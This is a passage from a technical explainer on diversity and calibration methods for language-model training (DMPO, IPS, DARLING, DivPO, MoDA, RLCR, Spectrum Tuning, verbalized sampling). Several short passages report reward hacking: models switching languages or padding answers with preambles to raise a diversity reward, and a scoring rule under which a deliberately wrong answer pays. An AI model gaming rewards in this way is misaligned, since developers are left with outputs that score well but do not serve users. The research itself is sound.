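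MARA's results in drug design are similarly mixed. In one task, MARA raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but a measure of how many structurally different groups those molecules formed fell from 67 to 59. In the other task, both numbers rose slightly.

### Matching rewards within a group

FlowRL, a method from 2025, sets the target probability of each response to exp(r/α) divided by Z, the sum of exp(r/α) over all possible responses, with no threshold for what counts as good. It trains a network to estimate Z, an idea from generative flow networks, which learn to sample outcomes in proportion to their reward. With this estimate, the model's probability for a single response can be compared with the target to see whether it is too high or too low.

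Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, object that FlowRL still minimizes a reverse KL, which they blame for collapse. Their alternative, *Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization* (DMPO), avoids estimating Z by looking only at the group of responses sampled for one prompt. It calculates two sets of shares for the group:

p(i) = exp( r(i)/α ) / Σ exp( r(j)/α )

q(i) = exp( φ(i) ) / Σ exp( φ(j) )

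where φ is the average log-probability per token of a response. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between p and q to GRPO's loss. Li and colleagues describe this as a stable approximation to minimizing the forward KL.

The approximation does nothing to preserve a response that the model never samples, because that response isn't in any group. It also counts repeated answers separately. If seven of eight responses give the same answer and all eight earn the same reward, the target gives that answer seven-eighths of the group's probability.

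Averaging over tokens causes another problem. According to the paper, a perfect match would make the model sample responses in proportion to exp(r/α). If α is 1 and two 200-token responses have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the first should be 1.1 times as likely as the second. But to make q match p, their average log-probabilities must differ by 0.1 nats per token, or 20 nats in total, which makes the first response about 500 million times as likely.

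DMPO produced better solutions than GRPO, but the main tests didn't count how many different solutions the model could produce. Li and colleagues trained models on ten kinds of optimization problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. They scored each solution against one from a standard heuristic and gave invalid solutions zero. DMPO averaged 43.9% on problems in text and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. It also raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.5% to 44.5%. The better solutions suggest that the model explored more during training, but its entropy was lower than GRPO's.

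FlowRL scored 38.9% on the image problems, only slightly better than GRPO, and 40.2% in mathematics, worse than GRPO. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, so they may understate FlowRL's performance.

### Counting outcomes

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work with *outcomes*, the results that responses reach, whatever route they take. Their method, *inverse probability scaling* (IPS), is therefore the best suited to preserving a model's spread of answers.

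They trace collapse to the average reward itself. For a model with one adjustable score per outcome and no sampling noise, they prove that

d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the one in the lead pulls further ahead.

The paper calls the result inevitable and the growth exponential, which overstates what happens when the correct answers earn equal rewards. As mistakes disappear, the average reward approaches the reward for a correct answer, so the advantages of both correct answers shrink towards zero and the drift slows. Suppose a model starts with 60% on one correct answer, 30% on another and 10% on a wrong one. By the time the error rate has fallen to 0.1%, the equation gives a split between the correct answers of about 91–9, which is a serious loss of variety but not yet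 total collapse. The theorem also assumes that training maximizes only the average reward, with no KL penalty to pull the answers back towards their original ratio.

IPS divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the sampled group:

new reward = r / max( frequency, ε )

where ε stops very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. Take again the group with five 1s, two 2s and one badly formatted answer, in which ordinary GRPO reinforces 1 more often. Each 1 now earns 1.6 and each 2 earns 4, so the two numbers earn the same total. The group's average is 2, which means that training raises the probability of 2 and slightly lowers that of 1.

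In theory, training converges when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where several hypotheses fit the evidence and all of them are known. The table shows the percentage of valid hypotheses that each model found with the same number of samples. All three methods used a KL penalty.

| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
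|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with IPS | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The gains are very large, and they are in distinct valid answers, not just distinct strings. The causal graph result depends on the settings. Across 15 combinations of group size and ε, the share recovered ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the headline figure is the highest of these. Larger groups didn't consistently help.

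A small grid experiment shows how IPS differs from rewarding randomness. Two destinations had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up going to the first destination almost every time. GRPO with IPS and the same kind of bonus kept visiting both about equally often, although it used only a few of the paths to each. The equivalent in a language model would be keeping both answers but losing many of the ways to word them.

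Like MARA, IPS gives equally rewarded answers equal shares, so it doesn't preserve calibrated uncertainty. When rewards differ, the shares are proportional to them and so depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Rewards of 1 and 0.75 lead to a 57–43 split, but adding 10 to both makes the split almost even. Reward models usually have no meaningful zero, so these shares have no clear interpretation on a contested question.

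IPS also relies on counting repeated outcomes. In mathematics, software can compare final answers, but two essays are almost never identical. If every response in a group is a separate outcome, all have the same frequency, and dividing by it doesn't change which responses training favours. To use IPS on open-ended text, a developer first has to decide which responses express the same answer.

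## Rewarding distinct answers and honest confidence directly

A developer can encourage distinct answers by training a judge to decide which responses mean the same thing, then rewarding those whose meaning few other samples share. For honest confidence, the developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number and score that number against the outcome. These methods measure the desired property directly, so they depend less on β and more on the quality of the measurement.

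### Rewarding answers that few other samples repeat

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which adds such a judge to GRPO. The judge is a classifier trained on human labels to predict whether two responses are equivalent.

Suppose the prompt asks for a short joke about programming and the model writes four. The classifier compares every pair and puts two in the same class because both play on the double meaning of "bug". Each joke's diversity is the share of the other three that fall in a different class. DARLING multiplies this share by the reward model's quality score and subtracts the group's average to get the advantage. The quality scores in the table are made up.

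| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Product | Advantage with DARLING | Advantage from quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "bug" joke | 0.90 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.26 |
| Second "bug" joke | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.11 |
| Good joke on another theme | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| Bad joke on another theme | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.44 |

Rewarding quality alone would reinforce the "bug" jokes most. DARLING instead gives the most reinforcement to the good joke that is unlike any of the others, and still makes the bad joke less likely.

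Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users. They compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO and with a version of DARLING that rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of unusual meanings.

| Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Distinct answers (NoveltyBench) | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
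| GRPO with four-word reward | 53.8% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

GRPO cut the number of distinct answers by more than half but barely changed the variety of wording. The four-word reward produced almost as much variety of wording as DARLING but far fewer distinct answers. This is some of the clearest evidence that rewarding varied text doesn't produce varied answers. DARLING also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and restoring it lowered the number of distinct answers to 3.35.

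On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B trained with DARLING reached 26.9% average accuracy and 61.0% pass@128, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% with GRPO. The four-word reward lowered average accuracy to 22.5%, below GRPO's. The model had learned to earn that reward by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

The classifier can make mistakes too, and DARLING's score on NoveltyBench may hide some of them. The benchmark counts distinct answers with a classifier trained on the same human labels as DARLING's own, so the two would often make the same mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the name of a single shop for a leather wallet, with no explanation. Llama-3.3-70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of explanation. Li and colleagues call the two Bellroy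 answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a shopper would count them as one answer.

DARLING doesn't preserve a model's uncertainty either. With only two possible answers and no KL penalty, the diversity of one answer in a large group is the probability of the other, so training settles on probabilities proportional to the answers' quality scores. Two equally good answers end up at 50–50 whatever the reference model's odds were, as they do with MARA and IPS. If a reward model gives a false answer a quarter of the true answer's score, the false one gets 20% of the probability. A checker that scores wrong answers zero avoids this, but most requests have no checker.

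### Preferring the rare to the common

A simpler approach keeps the training algorithm and changes the data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. Developers usually build DPO pairs from the best and worst responses in such a pool, but DivPO pairs the rarest good response, as the preferred answer, with the most common poor one, as the rejected answer. A threshold ρ determines which responses count as good or poor. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, responses scoring at least 7 are good and those scoring at most 3 are poor. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss with β = 0.1.

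The first test consisted of 10,000 requests for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows the number of distinct values as a share of correctly formatted outputs.

| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations | Correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 45.5% |
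| Same, after online DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 99.99% |
| Same, after online DivPO | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 100% |

The reward model rated the DivPO model's outputs about as highly as the DPO model's.

DivPO needs a definition of "rare", and Lanchantin and colleagues tried three: low probability under the model, infrequent words, and the verdict of a language-model judge. A rare first name is a different answer from a common one, but in longer text the rarest string may be the most common answer in unusual wording. When the task was to list five words for a story called "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words and 16 from the DivPO model contained 58. The DivPO words include "visionary", "farsighted" and "perspicacious", so part of the gain is synonyms. The probability criterion raised the number of unique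 words by 35% over the original model and the judge criterion raised it by only 2%, but counting unique words can't show whether using the judge led to more varied ideas.

A looser threshold increases variety but lowers quality. For paragraph-long stories, raising ρ from 1% to 50% increased the number of unique words from 709 to 921 but lowered the reward model's score from 0.164 to 0.153, below the original model's 0.161. In Li and colleagues' comparison on NoveltyBench, DivPO produced 4.34 distinct answers, about twice as many as GRPO but fewer than the untrained model.

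### Variety only on request

Both methods make a model more varied for every prompt, including those with one right answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) avoids this with MoDA, which ties variety to an instruction. During training, the same model receives six copies of each prompt, with the system messages "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. A developer can then leave the role out to get one ordinary answer, or run the prompt under several roles to get different ones. *PRISM* (2026) has a similar aim, and reports that drawing different solutions through a controllable interface kept samples varied during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

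MoDA first scores five responses from the original model to each prompt and uses those scores to set a quality threshold for it. A response below the threshold gets no credit for being different. A response above it earns

( 1 − cosine similarity to the nearest other response ) / 2

on top of its quality reward. Because the formula uses the nearest response, two near-duplicates both earn almost nothing, however unusual the other four are. Further penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

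With step-by-step reasoning turned off, MoDA raised Qwen3-8B's average embedding distance on open-ended prompts from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO and about 0.2 for DARLING. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 40 different ones, up from 18. Without a role, its average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 63% to 73%. With reasoning turned on, accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%. Much of the gain without reasoning may therefore come from fixing weaknesses that reasoning already made up for.

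The diversity figures are somewhat suspect because the training reward is itself an embedding distance. The score from a separate classifier, which checks whether responses imply one another, rose only from 0.40 to 0.47. With reasoning turned on, the embedding distance reached 0.91, close to the value for unrelated texts, which is strange for answers to the same prompt. On NoveltyBench, where the distance reached 0.80, quality fell from 4.9 to 3.4. In another run, a GLM-4 model padded its answers with preambles such as "As a model...", which its reward model didn't penalize.

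The reward also undervalues disagreement, since two opposed arguments with a similarity of 0.9 would earn only 0.05. Another limitation is that the roles don't show how often the model would give each answer. When the prompt asked for a book that often appears in lists of the best, the original model answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles gave six different titles, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. A reader couldn't tell from these titles which one the model rates highest.

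### Scoring the model's stated confidence

For factual questions, a developer may care more about how far to trust one answer than about seeing several. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't encourage a model to state its confidence accurately, because a model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.6 whether its stated confidence is 60% or 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

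R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which forecasters have used since 1950. Here is its effect on a model that is right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward when right | Reward when wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20 |

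For a model that is right with probability p, the average reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so accurate confidence earns the highest expected reward for any given answer. That reward is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so a model with accurate confidence gains nothing by choosing a worse answer that is easier to judge.

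Some scores that reward honesty lack this property. One example is the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the model by the negative log of the probability it gave to what happened. With this penalty, an honest model that is right 60% of the time would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. It could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns zero. Under the Brier score, the deliberately wrong answer also earns zero, but answering honestly averages 0.36.

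Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions without a KL term. They often removed paragraphs that the model needed to work out the answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
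| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on the simple reward, the calibration error was 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers, as one would expect from a model that claims to be certain nearly every time. Telling this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the error only to 0.34, so changing the reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration.

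An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Across repeated samples, the RLCR model sometimes gave several incompatible answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%. The confidence also estimates the chance of passing the check, which can differ from the chance of being right. HotpotQA's checker required an exact match with the reference answer, so a model could learn to state low confidence in a correct answer whose wording might not match.

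### Honest about an answer that never changes

Like a reward of 1 or 0, RLCR favours always giving the most likely answer, because p² is largest for that answer. For the photograph with the hat, a perfectly trained RLCR model would state a perfectly calibrated confidence, but its samples would collapse to "1920s, 43%" every time and never mention the 1930s, which are almost as likely.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They trained Qwen3-8B on descriptions of patients for whom several diagnoses were plausible and drew three responses to each. The share of distinct diagnoses was 0.62 after training with a reward of 1 or 0, and 0.50 after RLCR. On incomplete HotpotQA questions, the share was 0.59 with the 1-or-0 reward and 0.62 with RLCR. Training for honest confidence therefore did not reliably produce more distinct answers than training with the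 1-or-0 reward.

One remedy is to reward the model for a list of answers. The model reasons once and writes three different answers, each with its own confidence, and the reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. On the diagnosis task, 77% of the listed diagnoses were correct, compared with 65% of those from three separate RLCR samples, and the list used about a third as many tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single RLCR answer.

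A fixed list length also encourages the model to pad its answers when only one is plausible, and its stated confidences can fail to match its reasoning. In a sample output for a patient with fever who was coughing blood, the model ranked bronchitis below pneumonia in its reasoning but gave both a confidence of 30%.

### Repairing calibration afterwards

Developers often have only the finished model, so Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, recalibrate models already trained with RLHF or DPO. Their *calibration-aware fine-tuning* continues SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the negative log-probability of the correct letter as the loss. The loss is 0.5 nats when the model gives the correct letter a 60% probability and 4.6 nats when it gives it 1%, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

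Across four models, this fine-tuning reduced the ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07, and accuracy rose by one to four points. A GPT-4 judge preferred the fine-tuned models' chat responses to the originals' in 46 to 62% of comparisons, so the fine-tuning did little harm to what preference training had achieved. On a test from another source, a single temperature correction did as well as fine-tuning or better for two of the four models, but fine-tuning was clearly better for the other two.

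A second version also trains on the text of the questions. It made the models much more accurate, but required a calibration term to limit overconfidence. That term groups questions by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each group, and moves the confidence towards that accuracy. If answers given with about 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, training lowers the confidence towards 70%. When trained with this term alone, the model learned to guess at random, with an expected calibration error near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

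Unlike RLCR, this method changes the model's sampling probabilities, so a model that is 60% sure of B would answer B in about 60% of samples. But Xiao and colleagues tested it only on questions whose answer is a single letter, and left free-form answers to future work.

### Training on many draws from one distribution

*Spectrum Tuning* keeps the SFT loss but avoids the narrowing that comes from having one example answer per prompt. Each training text describes a task, then lists many outputs for it in random order. The data cover more than 90 tasks, with outputs such as one person's survey answers, poems in a given form or draws from a bell curve. The loss is computed only on the outputs. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it minimizes the loss by spreading its probability in the right proportions over every output that fits. For later outputs, it minimizes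 the loss by also updating on the earlier ones.

One test of Spectrum Tuning used 22 tasks with many valid answers that software could check, and counted the different valid answers a model gave in 100 attempts. Given only a description of the task, Gemma-3-12B reached 40.5 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6.2 for the better of its base and instruction-tuned versions. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 37.4 and 24.0. The base models scored lower because fewer than 20% of their outputs were valid, and the instruction-tuned Gemma did so because it kept repeating itself.

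Spectrum Tuning also brought models closer to the target proportions, which none of the diversity rewards is designed to do. On a set of international opinion questions, Gemma's Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers was 0.094 in the base model, 0.27 after instruction tuning and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. In 21 comparisons on unfamiliar datasets, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model ten times, tied ten times and lost once.

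The tuned models were worse assistants than instruction-tuned models, doing worse on general tests and often ignoring requirements such as "in five words". On one of two sets of chat prompts, they produced no more usable variety than a base model given a few examples. The method also needs data sampled from the distribution the developer wants. If a survey leaves out part of a population, the model learns proportions that exclude that group.

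### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed *verbalized sampling* to get around raters' bias towards typical text. It involves no training. The user asks the model for several responses with their probabilities, instead of just one response. Even a model that always produces its most likely response can give varied answers if that response is a list.

Asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain instruction to give all the answers, using simple questions that have many. With up to 100 answers allowed, the plain instruction covered 92.4% of the possible answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 89.3% with Llama and 77.6% with GPT-4o, and another version of it covered 93.8% and 87.2%.

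If a model that repeats one answer can list the others when asked, training has changed its default answer without erasing the others. Puri and colleagues' diagnosis models support this. When the model trained on single answers with a reward of 1 or 0 had to list three diagnoses, the share of distinct ones rose from 0.62 to 0.99, and the share of correct ones from 0.62 to 0.67. *Spectrum Tuning* also supports this. Its method reached the same average divergence from the target distributions whether it started from instruction-tuned weights or base models. Some of that may be new learning, but the test distributions weren't in the training data.

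The RLCR model also listed distinct diagnoses when asked to, but the share that were correct fell from 0.65 to 0.49. It probably included some of the extra answers only to fill the list.

A list also doesn't restore the original proportions. Each answer appears once, whether the base model gave it in 60% of samples or in 1%, so the only information about frequency is in the percentages the model writes beside the answers, which are also generated text. Software can draw an answer in proportion to those percentages, which avoids the difficulty instruction-tuned models have in sampling from a distribution they can describe, but the draws will be only as well calibrated as the percentages. A developer can check the percentages against an answer key if the question is factual, but if it is contested, readers could mistake a list of five positions with invented percentages for poll results.
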